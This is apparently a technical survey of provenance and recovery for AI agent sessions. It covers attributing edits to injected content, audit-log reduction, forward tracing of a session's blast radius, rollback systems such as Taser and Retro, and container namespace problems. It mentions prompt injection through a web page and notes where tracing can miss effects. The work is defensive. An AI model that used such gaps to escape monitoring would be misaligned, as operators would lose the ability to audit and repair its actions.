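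The extra run roughly doubles the tokens the agent's model processes, and tasks took about three times as long. Long tasks also give AttriGuard more chances to block a legitimate call. On travel tasks, which needed up to 18 tool calls, the Llama agent's success rate on harmless tasks fell by roughly 20%.

AttriGuard's test is narrower than a test of counterfactual influence because it rewrites W instead of removing it. If W only mentions that latin-1 is the right encoding, the rewritten page still contains that fact and the agent still proposes the edit. To test whether the edit depended on W at all, the operator would have to remove W completely and rerun the step without executing the new tool call.

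One run without W is not enough to tell whether W influenced the edit. In the small case above, the model would make the same edit 12% of the time without W, and a different one 12% of the time with W. Even with settings meant to prevent it, He and colleagues found some variation between runs. For a closed model, the operator can run the step 20 times with W and 20 times without, and count how often the edit appears. In this case, it should appear about 18 times with W and twice without. Yun and colleagues had only two runs of each kind for their one eligible case, and the original incident did not recur in any of them, so they could not tell whether the removed input had mattered.

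### Influence through earlier messages and summaries

Models often write a few sentences before a tool call. If the agent wrote "The page recommends latin-1, so I'll use that" and then made the edit, removing W while keeping that sentence would change the edit very little. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give a similar example, in which a model states that someone was born in 1990 and then gives their age. ContextCite may find no source for the age, because it follows from the model's own previous sentence. The operator has to trace the edit to the sentence, then the sentence to W.

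The same applies across turns. AttriGuard tests only the latest step, because it keeps the earlier actions fixed so that harmless differences between runs don't build up. If W led the agent to open config.yaml, the fixed history already contains that decision, so the test misses that effect. Replaying the whole session without W would include such effects, but two replays may differ for reasons unrelated to W.

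When the harness has replaced old messages with a summary, the operator can no longer remove W from the prompt directly. Removing the whole summary would not isolate W's effect, because the summary also contains everything else the agent had learned. Instead, the operator can generate a second summary from the original history without W, then run the edit step with each summary. Summaries also vary between runs, so the test needs several with W and several without it. It also requires the original text. ContextRender would make such a test possible because it keeps complete tool results in storage after dropping them from the prompt.

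### Giving the output every label

Conservative labelling doesn't try to find out which inputs mattered. It gives a response the labels of everything in its prompt:

L(response) = L(item 1) ∪ L(item 2) ∪ … ∪ L(item k)

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) applies this rule in FIDES, a Microsoft system that labels data by whether it is trusted and who may read it. A response is untrusted if any item in the prompt is untrusted, and only people who may read every item may read the response. The researchers describe the rule as sound but possibly too conservative.

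If each source has its own label, the rule catches every recorded input that influenced a write, whether the model copied it, paraphrased it or drew an inference from it. The rule needs no extra model calls and works with closed models. But it shows only that an input was in the context. Once W enters the context, every later response gets W's label, and so does every file the agent writes from those responses.

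FIDES limits the spread by keeping untrusted results out of the main model's context. It stores W in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The main model can pass the variable to a tool, or have a separate model without tools answer a question about its contents in a fixed format. If the question is whether W recommends latin-1, the answer carries at most one bit. W can still change the edit through that bit, so FIDES labels the answer as untrusted and records that it is only a yes or no. A policy can then accept or reject the answer.

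With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every prompt injection in AgentDojo and completed more tasks than a basic agent using the same model (8% more with GPT-4o and 16% more with OpenAI's o1). *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) groups CaMeL with FIDES because both keep untrusted data out of the main model's context. CaMeL also stopped every attack in the tests by He and colleagues, but on Gemini it completed only 38% of harmless tasks, compared with 58% for an agent without a defence.

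Like most byte-level trackers, FIDES doesn't control implicit flows, because controlling them would rule out too many tool calls. If W led the agent to leave a file unchanged, there is no write to label.

*SafeFlow* (Dai, Ying and colleagues, 2026) copies labels along messages between cooperating agents, but its default set has only seven labels, such as one for sensitive reads. An operator could learn that an edit followed a sensitive read, but not which file was read. Zhang's Agent libOS keeps references to the individual sources alongside its labels, which is more useful for provenance.

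Costa and colleagues also describe a method, developed by Siddiqui and colleagues, for removing labels safely. A program estimates which messages influenced a response, then generates the response again from those messages alone, so the new response needs only their labels. If the program leaves out W, and no remaining message contains anything derived from it, W cannot have influenced the new edit. A wrong estimate would make the edit worse, but it wouldn't make the edit's provenance false. The harness has to do this before it writes config.yaml, so the method can't determine what influenced an existing edit.

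## Storing and shrinking the graph

Whole-system recording produces so many events that keeping them for weeks or months takes a lot of storage. Xu, Wu and colleagues reported in *High Fidelity Data Reduction for Big Data Security Dependency Analyses* (2016) that an average desktop generated more than a million events a day and a server 10 to 100 times as many. Events from a hundred computers took up more than 200 GB of database storage a day, or about 1 KB per event.

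Nearly all of these events are reads and writes. In *Dependence-Preserving Data Compaction for Scalable Forensic Analysis* (2018), Hossain, Wang and colleagues found that reads and writes made up between 92% and 99% of the events in five datasets. On their laboratory servers, a process typically opened the same file or other object twice and made three to five reads or writes each time. In *Kernel-Supported Cost-Effective Audit Logging for Causality Tracking*, Ma, Zhai and colleagues likewise attribute the Linux audit system's high storage overhead to redundant events, which they remove with a cache in the kernel.

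Most of this repetition adds nothing to a trace. An event can go if every trace returns the same nodes without it.

### Merging repeated edges

Xu and colleagues call their main method causality-preserving reduction. It merges two events of the same type between the same two nodes if nothing happened in between that could make a trace treat them differently. Let e₁ and e₂ both run from node u to node v, with e₂ ending later. The method may merge them only if both of these conditions hold:

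- **Nothing new entered u.** No event e from a node other than v into u has end(e) > end(e₁) and start(e) < end(e₂).
- **Nothing left v.** No event e from v to a node other than u has end(e) > start(e₁) and start(e) < start(e₂).

The first condition means that u had the same inputs to pass on each time. The second means that no other node could have received the first transfer without the second. The merged event runs from start(e₁) to end(e₂). For file reads and writes, both events must also use the same file descriptor.

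Suppose P1 also uses a file of region names, and a preview program, P2, opens summary.csv before P1 has finished:

| Event | Time | Edge |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1–2 | data.csv → P1 |
| B | 3–4 | data.csv → P1 |
| C | 5–6 | P1 → summary.csv |
| D | 7–8 | regions.csv → P1 |
| E | 9–10 | summary.csv → P2 |
| F | 11–12 | P1 → summary.csv |

Events A and B can merge into one event lasting from time 1 to time 4, because nothing entered data.csv between times 2 and 4 and nothing left P1 between times 1 and 3.

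C and F cannot merge, because D entered P1 between their end times and E left summary.csv between their start times. If a program merged them, the merged event would last from 5 to 12. A backward trace from E would follow the merged event to P1 and then include D, which started before E ended. The trace would list regions.csv as a possible origin of what P2 read, although P1 wrote nothing to summary.csv after it read the region names and before P2 read the file.

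Xu and colleagues tested the method on a month of data from 31 Linux and Windows machines, with more than 10 billion events. It removed 56% of the data on average, with reductions of 68% for compilers and language interpreters on Linux and only 21% for databases. In 20,000 backward traces from random events, the method added no false connections. Blindly merging repeated events within ten seconds of each other added false connections in 13.9% of the traces.

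A second, less precise method handles bursts, in which a process alternates rapidly between many files. If a process has more than 20 events in five seconds, the method treats the process and everything it touches as a group and checks only the flows that enter or leave the group. This raised the total reduction to 70%, but 45 of the 20,000 traces gained false connections. The risk is greater for traces that start inside a burst, where the method doesn't preserve the order of events. Compilers and installers would often exceed the threshold, and an operator may well want to start a trace from a file that one of them wrote.

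### Full and source dependence

Hossain and colleagues argue that causality-preserving reduction is stricter than it needs to be. Suppose P1 reads a block of data.csv, writes a block of summary.csv, and repeats this 1,000 times. Because the reads and writes alternate, causality-preserving reduction can't merge any of the 2,000 events. But if no other process changes data.csv in the meantime, two edges are enough to show where summary.csv came from.

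They therefore define weaker guarantees in terms of what a trace can reach:

- **Full dependence:** a backward trace from any node at any time returns the same nodes as before. So does a forward trace, if it starts when the node has just gained a new ancestor or at the beginning of the record. (An ancestor is any node that a backward trace would reach.)
- **Source dependence:** a backward trace from any node at any time finds the same sources, and a forward trace from any source finds the same nodes. A source is a node with no incoming edges, such as a network connection or a file that existed before recording began.

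The restriction on forward traces is based on the assumption that a file or process can start carrying something harmful only when it receives new input. An investigator therefore needs to trace forward only from those moments.

To apply full dependence, the program gives nodes versions and drops a read or write if the latest version of its source node already has an edge to its destination node. It never drops events such as program starts, file renames and file deletions. It processed about 860,000 events per second on one core of a laptop.

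The five datasets came from two desktops in a DARPA exercise and three laboratory servers. On average, full dependence reduced the number of events by a factor of 7, source dependence by a factor of 9.2, and the team's own version of causality-preserving reduction by a factor of 1.8. With full dependence, a graph of 72.6 million events fitted into 111 MB of memory, and a backward and forward search together took about a millisecond.

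The difference between the two guarantees matters more than the difference in size when tracing everything an AI agent's session affected. Full dependence covers the forward trace because the trace starts at P0's creation, when P0 gains its first ancestors. Source dependence does not cover it, because P0 is not a source. Suppose one parent process starts two copies of the same program, each copy reads only data.csv, and both then write to notes.txt. After the first write, notes.txt already depends on every source the second copy has. Under source dependence, the reduction can therefore drop the second write, and a forward trace from the second copy would miss notes.txt.

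Full dependence can also lose information that an operator needs. Suppose the AI agent edits config.yaml, receives another response from the model's server, and edits the file again two minutes later. The implementation by Hossain and colleagues treats everything read from one network address and port within about ten minutes as a single source, so P0 gains no new ancestor and the reduction may drop the second write. The list of changed files is still correct, but the operator can no longer use time to match the second edit to its turn. Causality-preserving reduction would keep both writes, because P0 received the response between them.

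### Removing files that no longer exist

Programs delete many of the files they create. In *LogGC*, Lee, Zhang and Xu (2013) borrow the idea of garbage collection, in which a language runtime frees memory that nothing refers to. LogGC starts from the files and processes that exist now and reads the log backward, keeping each event that could have influenced one of them and discarding the rest.

This supports backward traces from anything that still exists, but a forward trace also has to show what an intruder deleted. Keeping a record of every deletion would take a lot of space. In five one-day logs, users' programs accessed 30,872 files and deleted 21,556 of them. LogGC therefore discards the deletion records of temporary files, which it defines as files that only one process ever touched. About 80% of the deleted files met this definition. For any other deleted file, LogGC keeps the records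 of the deletion and of earlier inputs to the process that deleted it, but it can still discard the records of writes to the file.

Consider an AI agent that writes fix.py, runs it and deletes it. P0 writes the script and a Python process reads it, so it isn't a temporary file under this definition. What survives depends on what the script did:

- If it changed a file that still exists, LogGC keeps that write, the Python process's read of fix.py, and P0's write of fix.py. The whole chain remains.
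- If it only printed a result, LogGC keeps the record that P0 deleted fix.py, but can discard who wrote it and the fact that anyone ran it.

The second outcome follows from a rule that treats text written to standard output as a dead end. The rule is reasonable when a person reads the text on a screen, but a harness sends the text back to the model, so it can influence every later edit. An operator who uses garbage collection with AI agents should make sure the collector treats this output as data sent to P0.

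It is less clear whether garbage collection preserves evidence of network activity. Lee and colleagues write that LogGC keeps the history of a deleted malicious library if the library sent any packets. Michael, Mink and colleagues (2020), in *On the Forensic Validity of Approximated Audit Logs*, warn that LogGC may well destroy evidence of data leaving the machine because sockets are short-lived. The safest choice is to exempt outgoing connections from garbage collection.

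In its headline results, LogGC made logs 14 times smaller on users' machines and 37 times smaller on servers. These reductions depend on splitting processes into BEEP's units, splitting database files into records, and using applications' own logs. Without these additions, the basic method removed only 0.07% of Firefox's events, because it must keep all of a process's earlier inputs if even one output survives. In the datasets used by Hossain and colleagues, less than 3% of operations involved files that a program later deleted, so garbage collection could not have removed more than that.

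### Merging routine start-up reads

Tang, Li and colleagues (2018) found that data analysis programs such as Python, R and Matlab accessed an average of 927 files as they started. The same program usually loads the same libraries and settings each time, so their system, NodeMerge, learns these sets and stores each as a template. When Python starts again, a single edge from the template replaces the separate reads. A query can still expand the template into its files.

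NodeMerge's templates include only files that nobody has written to since the start of the operator's retained logs. These files have no recorded history, so merging them can't hide a path. If a program changes one of the files, NodeMerge deletes every template that contains it and records later reads individually.

The test data came from 75 machines over 27 days and contained 4.17 billion events in 1,337 GB, or about 321 bytes per event. Storage for data analysis programs shrank by a factor of 75.7, and for development tools by 13.5. Compared with data already shrunk by causality-preserving reduction, the factors were 32.6 and 6.8. Backward traces from 11,587 random events gave the same results before and after the reduction. Learning the templates took an hour a day on a central server.

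This method suits coding agents well because they start the same few tools over and over. However, it can't merge the files of a newly installed package, because they are too recent to count as unchanged. An AI agent that builds a fresh Python environment for each task would keep producing such files. An administrator can give trusted software an artificially old date so that its files can be merged. This is a bad idea for packages that an AI agent chose, because the operator may later need the link between the installation and the programs that loaded the package.

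### Compressing without discarding anything

Lossless compression avoids these choices because a program can restore every event, but searching the compressed data is difficult. Tang and colleagues rule out ordinary compression tools such as 7-Zip for logs that investigators query often, because each query would first have to unpack the data. Other methods compress the graph itself by storing a repeated structure once and recording only how similar structures differ from it.

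A better file format alone can save a lot of space. Hossain and colleagues replaced repeated file names and other long values with numbers, and they shortened the names of operations. This made their logs eight times smaller on average, and 35 times smaller when they also removed redundant events using full dependence. Ordinary compression afterward would save more space.

### What reduced logs lose

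Michael and colleagues independently tested their own implementations of these methods. They staged six attacks in virtual machines and measured how much of each log remained after reduction. To measure causal evidence, they took the events that causality-preserving reduction would keep and counted how many of them another method also kept. In a stricter version, they counted only the events that distinguish the attack from normal activity.

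| Method | Reduction on a DARPA dataset | Attack-specific events kept in the six attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Causality-preserving reduction | 23% | 100% |
| Garbage collection | 38% | 96–99% |
| Full and source dependence | 85% and 91% | 7–17% in the two worst cases, 85–94% in the best |

The 100% is true by construction, since the measure uses that method's own rule. The low figures for full and source dependence are compatible with successful traces. Michael and colleagues counted events, while Hossain and colleagues proved that their methods preserve which nodes a trace finds, and got identical sets of nodes in tests on five attacks. The lost events mostly repeat a connection that remains in the graph, but they also show when and how often something happened. Linking an edit to a turn requires that information, even if listing the affected files does not.

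Michael and colleagues also propose their own method, LogApprox, which kept all the attack-specific events. It groups files with similar names that one process uses, replaces their names with a pattern, and merges the repeated edges. This makes it a poor choice for tracing artifacts. If an AI agent writes results_01.csv through results_40.csv, LogApprox could leave a single node called something like results_*.csv, and the operator could not tell from the graph which files the session had changed.

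### An estimate for AI agent sessions

The storage a session needs is approximately

storage = events × bytes per event × fraction kept

The 45 coding-agent sessions that Khan and Kumar K S examined averaged about 450 tool executions each. The number of events per execution is an assumption. A command probably produces one or two hundred, given the tens of kilobytes of raw trace per command that Wu and colleagues measured. Suppose 430 executions produce 150 events each, and the other 20 are builds, test runs and package installs that produce 45,000 each. The session then has about 965,000 events, and the 20 heavy commands produce 93% of them.

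If the machine also runs ten such sessions a day, on top of an ordinary desktop's million daily events, the total is 11 million events a day. The table shows the storage needed for 30 days at 321 bytes per event, the figure from the NodeMerge database, and at 17 bytes, the average size of eAudit's compact records.

| Format | No reduction | Causality-preserving reduction (44% kept) | Full dependence (one-seventh kept) |
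|---|---|---|---|
| Database, 321 bytes per event | 106 GB | 47 GB | 15 GB |
| Compact log, 17 bytes per event | 5.6 GB | 2.5 GB | 0.8 GB |

The fractions come from office machines, desktops and servers, so the graph of an AI agent's work may shrink by more or less. The real savings in bytes would also be somewhat smaller, because merging edges doesn't remove file names and command lines. The compact log would need an index for fast searches. The least certain number is the 45,000 events for a heavy command. If it were ten times higher, storing a month of unreduced events in the database would take about 880 GB.

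Since heavy commands dominate the total, an operator should choose reductions that suit them:

| Command | What works well | What to avoid |
|---|---|---|
| Build | Merging a compiler's repeated reads and writes of the same file | Treating the whole build as one burst, which can hide the order in which tools read and wrote files |
| Test run | Templates for the files that each new test process loads | Discarding printed results that the harness passed to the model |
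| Package install | Merging repeated writes to each file; a compact format | Replacing file names with patterns; back-dating files so that templates include them |
| Temporary script | Keeping every event until someone has reviewed the session | Garbage collection that ignores printed output |

Records of package installs will shrink least, because each new file needs at least one edge, and those edges are part of what the operator wants to know. On the estimate above, causality-preserving reduction alone could keep a month of events from one developer's machine under 50 GB. Full dependence becomes worthwhile for hundreds of machines or a year of history, and an operator can still limit it to older events and keep the exact times for recent sessions.

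## Tracing forward from a session to everything it affected

An operator who has the stored events can find a session's blast radius with a short program. It marks the session's first process, then reads the events in time order and copies the mark along each edge:

```
marked = {root process}
for each event (source → target), in time order:
    if source is in marked:
        add target to marked
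```

The program should also save the event that first marked each node. The operator can then follow those events back from any file on the list to see how the session reached it.

### The trace on the example session

| Event | Edge | Does the source have the mark? | Newly marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | README.md, data.csv and W → P0 | No | None |
| 4 | P0 → clean.py | Yes | clean.py |
| 5 | P0 → P1 | Yes | P1 |
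| 6 | clean.py → P1 | Yes | None, because P1 already has the mark |
| 7 | data.csv → P1 | No | None |
| 8 | P1 → summary.csv | Yes | summary.csv |
| 9 | P0 → config.yaml | Yes | config.yaml |
| 10 | P0 → R | Yes | R |
| 11 | config.yaml → P9 | Yes | P9 |
| 12 | P9 → report.html | Yes | report.html |

A program that had read config.yaml before event 9 would not get the mark, because the file didn't have it yet.

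The scan takes constant time per event, so its total time is proportional to the number of events since the session began. Fetching the events can take longer than checking them. Taser, a recovery system from 2005, took roughly an hour to trace a week of events at about 13 million a day, and about 80% of that time went to database queries. Indexing events by source would let the program fetch only those that leave marked nodes.

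This version treats each event as instantaneous. Real transfers can overlap, especially after a reduction has merged several into one, and no single sort order handles every overlap. The program can instead store the earliest time at which marked data could have reached each node. If an event e runs from u to v and ended after arrival(u), then

arrival(v) = max(arrival(u), start(e)),

and the program keeps the smallest value it finds for v. Visiting nodes in order of arrival time means it has to process each node only once.

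A forward trace is complete only up to the moment it is run. In the example session, a trace run in the afternoon would list config.yaml but not report.html, and the operator could still correct config.yaml before P9 ran. *Airlock* (Zhan, Forough et al., 2026) applies a similar time-ordered rule to groups of cooperating AI agents. In one of its tests, a smart-home assistant read a corrupted schedule. By the time an alert came, the error had reached 15 of 81 tasks and caused seven wrong lamp commands, and 13 more wrong commands followed if nobody intervened. Blocking the schedule then prevented none of the 13, because the assistant had already read it.

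### Three sets of files

The trace puts three kinds of file on one list, and an operator should keep them apart:

| Set | In the example | What the operator needs to find it |
|---|---|---|
| Files the harness process wrote | clean.py, config.yaml | P0's writes, which the harness's log may also contain |
| Files written by processes the session started | summary.csv | The process tree and its writes |
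| Files that other processes wrote after reading something from the session | report.html | The full forward trace |

The first two rows show what the AI agent changed. The file report.html might now be wrong too, but the evidence for that is weaker because P9, which read config.yaml, may not have used the setting that the agent edited.

*Agentic process evidence* (2026) defines "blast radius" more broadly than any of these sets, as the harness and every component the agent can influence inside it. That definition is useful for setting permissions before a session. A forward trace shows what the session could have influenced given what actually happened, which is usually far less.

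### Agent-Warden: marking as events happen

Agent-Warden, the kernel recorder that Cui and colleagues tested on a similar delayed read, does this marking while the machine runs. It has four rules:

- **Starting a process:** a child takes its parent's mark, and a process keeps its mark when it loads a new program.
- **Writing:** a file takes the mark of a process that writes to it. The mark belongs to the inode, so it survives a rename.
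- **Reading:** a process takes the mark of a file that it reads.
- **Exiting:** when a child exits, its parent takes the child's mark.

Agent-Warden checks each operation as it returns, so a failed or empty read doesn't spread the mark.

Cui and colleagues write all four rules as one formula. Let τ be a row of bits, one for each process and file, with 1 meaning marked. For each event, let C be a matrix of zeros with a single 1, in the row of the source and the column of the target. The new marks are

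τ(t+1) = τ(t) ∨ (τ(t) ⊗ C(t)),

where ∨ means OR, and ⊗ is matrix multiplication with AND in place of multiplication and OR in place of addition. Because C contains only one 1, the formula can change only the target's bit, which becomes 1 if the source's bit is 1. Agent-Warden therefore makes one small update per event and never builds the matrix. It also sends each edge to a program outside the kernel, which assembles the graph.

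One version of Agent-Warden stores the marks in a table indexed by process ID, which works on older kernels but needs code to remove old entries. The other attaches them to the kernel's own structures for processes and files, so the kernel frees the marks along with those structures.

The file test ran in four configurations, with each of these two versions tested on an x86-64 machine and on an ARM64 machine. It succeeded in all 30 runs of each configuration, and the team checked every graph by hand. In the recorded example, the unrelated process read the file tens of seconds after the agent's main work had ended. The delay between event 9 and P9's run that night was much longer.

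The team measured the overhead by running 1,000 cycles of starting processes, running commands, and reading, writing and renaming files. On the x86-64 machine, the cycle took 0.2% longer with the table and 1.1% longer with the attached marks, but both differences were smaller than the variation between rounds. On the ARM64 machine, the overhead was 3.5% with either version.

A restart between events 9 and 11 could break the chain, as with the labels in Bao and colleagues' AgentLoupe. The marks on files can also disappear when memory runs short and the kernel discards its copy of an inode. An operator who had stored every event could still find the link by rerunning the scan.

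Agent-Warden also doesn't follow pipes, sockets or memory-mapped files. This matters little for pipes between the session's own commands, since every command already inherits the mark from P0. But if the session sends data to a program that was already running, such as a local database server, that program and everything it writes will stay unmarked.

### Why marking the parent enlarges the result

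The exit rule partly makes up for the missing pipes. In the team's test, the unrelated monitoring script ran *cat* to read the marked file, then wrote to a log. When *cat* exited, its mark passed to the script and then to the log. Without the exit rule, the log would have stayed unmarked.

But a parent is marked even when it used nothing from the child. Suppose the scheduler starts P9, which reads config.yaml and exits. The scheduler is now marked, and under the rule for starting processes, so is every job it starts afterward. The next night's backup and log clean-up would be included in the blast radius, although neither used anything from the session.

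Linux can make this problem worse because the kernel assigns a new parent to any process whose parent has already exited. The new parent may be systemd, the program that starts most services on many Linux machines. Cui and colleagues acknowledge that the exit rule may then mark systemd instead of the original parent. Applied literally, the rules would then mark every service systemd started afterward.

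A parent process learns at least whether the command succeeded when its child exits, so these edges are worth keeping. An operator can store them as a separate type, leave them out of the main trace, and add them when checking a particular process. They matter less if the recorder follows pipes.

Similar labels can also stop an action before it happens. *ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that spreads labels in the kernel when processes start, read, write or connect, and checks them against rules. For example, a rule could block network connections from any process that has read a password file. ActPlane stores a set of labels as 64 bits, so copying them takes a single OR operation. Its overhead was 1.9% to 8.4%. The labels only accumulate, and the team acknowledges that a long session may end up with too many.

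### Taser: undoing what marked processes wrote

Once the operator has the list, the next job is usually repair. Research on AI agents has mostly left this out. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) found that only 27 of 435 works offered any way to roll back. Operating-system researchers worked on repair much earlier, for machines that had been broken into.

*The Taser Intrusion Recovery System* (Goel, Po and colleagues, 2005) starts with a backward trace from a suspicious file to the source of the attack. After an administrator confirms the source, a forward trace marks everything it affected. Taser then restores each marked file from an earlier snapshot and reapplies the legitimate changes made before the file was marked. It leaves unmarked files unchanged.

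The team tested Taser on a web server kept busy for a week by simulated users. They staged four attacks and two administrator mistakes, and tried several rules for deciding which reads should spread the mark. The table gives the range across the six cases when recovery began a week later.

| Method | Legitimate changes undone | Unwanted changes missed |
|---|---|---|
| Restore everything from a snapshot | 2,557–5,338 | 0 |
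| Follow reads of file contents, names and attributes | 0–11 | 0 |
| Follow reads of contents only | 0–11 | 0–2 |
| Follow no file reads, only the execution of marked files | 0 | 0–2 |

All three tracing rules did far better than the snapshot. But the last one would be a poor choice for the example session, because it would leave out report.html, given that P9 only read config.yaml. The low numbers for the other two depend on a list of exempt files that the team adjusted by hand.

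Taser settles many conflicts itself. If a user has put a file in a directory that the intruder created, Taser keeps the file and renames the directory so that somebody will look at it. It can't merge file contents, so when a legitimate program changes a file after the intruder did, a person has to decide what the file should contain. In one case, the intruder deleted database records and other users then added new ones. Taser restored the database to its state before the deletion, and the team couldn't recover the later additions.

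### Retro: running the affected programs again

In the example, Taser would restore report.html to its version from before P9's run, so the operator would lose that night's report. Retro, which Kim, Wang and colleagues, in *Intrusion Recovery Using Selective Re-execution*, introduced in 2010, would produce a corrected one:

1. The operator names event 9 as the action to undo, and Retro restores the old config.yaml.
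2. Retro finds that P9 would now read different text, so it runs P9 again.
3. P9 writes a new report.html. If the new report is identical to the old one, Retro leaves alone any program that read it.

The comparison in the last step avoids most of the repair work. In one attack, an intruder changed the administrator's password, and every later login read the same password file. Retro reran only the function that looks up a user's entry, and stopped wherever the result was unchanged. It repaired one process and four files, compared with the 430 processes and 274 files it would have repaired without these comparisons.

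Retro repaired all ten attacks it was tested on, including Taser's six cases. Six of the ten repairs needed no human help. Two needed a person to confirm that a login session belonged to the attacker, and two needed a person to redo some work by hand. The hardest case was a tampered version of the program that accepts remote logins. Retro could identify every affected session, but it couldn't make the users' own computers log in again.

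An AI agent's session has the same problem. To remove the effect of the page W but keep the session, Retro would have to rerun P0, which would now send the model a different request. Retro would then stop and ask the operator what to do about the changed network traffic. If the operator chose to resend the request, the model might respond differently. Retro is therefore better suited to repairing what ordinary programs did with a session's output than to repairing the session itself.

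Recording enough for a rerun takes a lot of processor time and storage. On a single processor core, Retro slowed a conference's paper-submission site by 35% and produced 4 GB of logs a day. For continuous kernel builds and a busy web server, the slowdown was 89–127%, with 100–150 GB of logs a day. A second core for logging reduced that slowdown to 18–33%. An AI agent that often compiles code would be closer to the kernel builds. Kim, Chandra and Zeldovich later extended the approach to several machines in an early prototype called DARE.

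*From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) applies the same pattern to notes that an AI agent saves between sessions. Its program traces forward from a faulty note, keeps any conclusion that has independent support, and reruns only the steps that the final answer needs. It corrected the answer in 85.3% of 150 test cases, compared with 77.3% when a language model planned the repair. However, the same fault came back in 26.6% of cases, versus 12.1% for the other method, which recomputed more.

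### What to store besides the graph

The graph identifies what to repair, but undoing a change also takes information that an ordinary event doesn't contain:

| What the session did | What the operator needs to undo it |
|---|---|
| Overwrote a file | The old contents |
| Deleted a file | The contents, name, directory, owner and permissions |
| Created a file | The name, and a check that nobody has added to the file since |
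| Renamed a file | The old name and directory |
| Changed permissions | The old permissions |

Retro combines periodic snapshots with a log of the data in each write, so it can rebuild versions between two snapshots. When a program deletes a file, Retro moves the inode to a hidden directory and can later link it back under its old name. YoloFS, the file system Zhong and colleagues built for AI agents, saves a new copy of a file when a later command changes it, so a user can return to the state of the files after any command.

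Tools for AI agents often store less than the table requires. The undo log in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) covers only changes made through the agent's own file tools, so the system also saves the project folder in a hidden Git repository at each step that changes files. *AgentRewind* (2026) describes snapshots that omit empty directories and most permissions. They also omit the history of a Git repository at the top of the workspace, so an agent's commits remain after its files are restored.

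Restoring even a perfect copy of a file can erase work that somebody has done since. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, had an agent edit a file, added a later edit by somebody else, then tried three ways of undoing the agent's change. Restoring the old copy erased the later edit every time. It was safe to restore the copy only if the file hadn't changed since the agent's edit, but this left the repair to a person. A three-way merge, which compares the old copy, the agent's version and the current file, removed only the agent's edit when the two changes were in different paragraphs. When they were on the same line, it also left the decision to a person. Similarly, removing a database table that the agent had created also erased a row that somebody had added later.

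An operator should therefore check the graph for later writes before restoring a file. If P0 was the last process to write config.yaml, the operator can restore the old copy. If a colleague has edited the file since, the operator needs to merge the old copy with those edits.

### A shared file that marks the whole machine

Suppose the session installs a package, and the installer updates an index that every program on the machine uses to find packages. The next day, 300 unrelated processes read the index, and each writes five files. The trace marks all 1,500 files as affected by the session. If one of them is another shared file, such as a cache, the trace also marks its readers, and within days it may have marked most of the machine.

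"The Taser Intrusion Recovery System" describes two cases in which a shared file caused forward tracing to mark too much later activity. In one, a photo gallery on the test server read a common data file on every request, so a single intruder's upload marked all later visitors. In the other, the intruder added an account to the password file, which marked every later login.

Goel and colleagues exempted these files from spreading the mark, but the exemption can hide real effects. The intruder with the new account logged in again two days later and stored two more files. With the password file exempt, two of the three tracing rules missed those two files.

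Retro's method avoids that choice. If a program looked up one package in the index, and that package's entry was the same before and after the session, the program got the right answer and the trace can stop there. But the recorder needs code to look up an entry. Retro's developers wrote this code for the password file, and a package index would need its own.

Without such code, the operator can run the trace twice, once with the shared file passing on the mark and once without. The operator can first check the files that appear in both results. If the new package turns out to be harmful, the operator can then check a second list of the files marked only through the shared file. Goel and colleagues compared their rules in a similar way and found that the changes on which all the rules agreed were the most likely to be correct.

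### A missing edge that hides a changed file

The opposite failure, leaving an affected file off the list, can happen when the recorder loses an event. The effect depends on which event is lost. In the example, losing event 5 would change nothing, because P1 also gets the mark by reading clean.py. Losing event 9 would remove config.yaml, P9 and report.html. Losing any one of six of the 12 events (4, 8, 9, 10, 11 or 12) would leave out at least one item.

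Comparing the disk with the graph can reveal lost writes, but not lost reads. If config.yaml differs from its last snapshot but the graph has no write to it, the recorder missed a write. When the recorder misses the read in event 11, the graph still shows P9 writing report.html, and nothing about that write looks wrong. For important files like report.html, the operator can check what the program normally reads, or run it again after the repair and see whether the output changes.

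A session can also affect a program by removing something. Suppose the AI agent deletes a settings file, and P9 fails to find it and uses default settings instead. No data passes from the session to P9, so Agent-Warden would not mark P9 or its report. During repair, Retro can restore the settings file, detect that P9's search for it would now succeed, and run P9 again.

*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) recommends that any claim of recovery should specify which affected items have been repaired and tested, which still can't be reached, and what remains uncertain. For a forward trace, that means giving the operator the list of files, any periods when the recorder was off or dropped events, and any types of data flow it doesn't record.

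## Recording provenance in containers and virtual machines

In the example session, P0, P1 and P9 run side by side on one machine. Many operators instead run an AI agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment that they delete when the session ends. The sandbox is usually a container or a virtual machine. A container is a group of ordinary processes that share the host's kernel but have their own view of files, process numbers and network addresses. A virtual machine runs its own kernel on simulated hardware. A recorder in the host's kernel can capture every system call made by processes in a container, but very little of what happens inside a virtual machine.

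### Namespaces and misleading names

Linux uses namespaces to give a container its own view of the system. Each namespace provides a group of processes with its own version of one type of resource. Process 7 in one container is unrelated to process 7 in another, and the two have different process IDs on the host. Likewise, /tmp/out can be a different file in every container.

*CLARION* (Chen, Irshad and colleagues, 2021) shows how a provenance graph can break when a process has one number inside a container and another on the host. Suppose process P0 is number 1 in its container and 2976 on the host. It starts P1, which is number 10 in the container and 3030 on the host. The Linux audit record of the launch identifies P0 as 2976 but P1 as 10, because the system call returns the number that is valid inside the container. P1's later events are recorded under 3030. The recorder therefore creates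 two nodes for P1, and a forward trace from P0 stops at node 10, missing the later events attached to node 3030.

A recorder that identifies files by name may merge separate files from different containers. For example, if one session writes /tmp/out in its container and another session reads /tmp/out in a different container, the recorder may treat the two files as one. The graph then contains a path between sessions that never exchanged data.

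CLARION, an extension of SPADE, corrects four namespaces:

| Namespace | Error in the graph | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| Process numbers | One process splits into two nodes | A kernel module translates the returned number into the host's number |
| Mounts (file paths) | Different files merge | CLARION adds the host path of the container's root directory |
| Network | Different sockets merge, or a connection has no matching socket | CLARION follows the kernel's address translation and labels each socket with its namespace |
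| Shared memory and message queues | Different objects merge | CLARION labels each object with its namespace |

CLARION corrects paths by relying on how container engines such as Docker start a container. The container's first process moves to a directory on the host and then makes that directory its root. CLARION saves the directory's path and puts it in front of every path that the process and its descendants use. In Docker, /tmp/out becomes a path in the container's own directory under /var/lib/docker.

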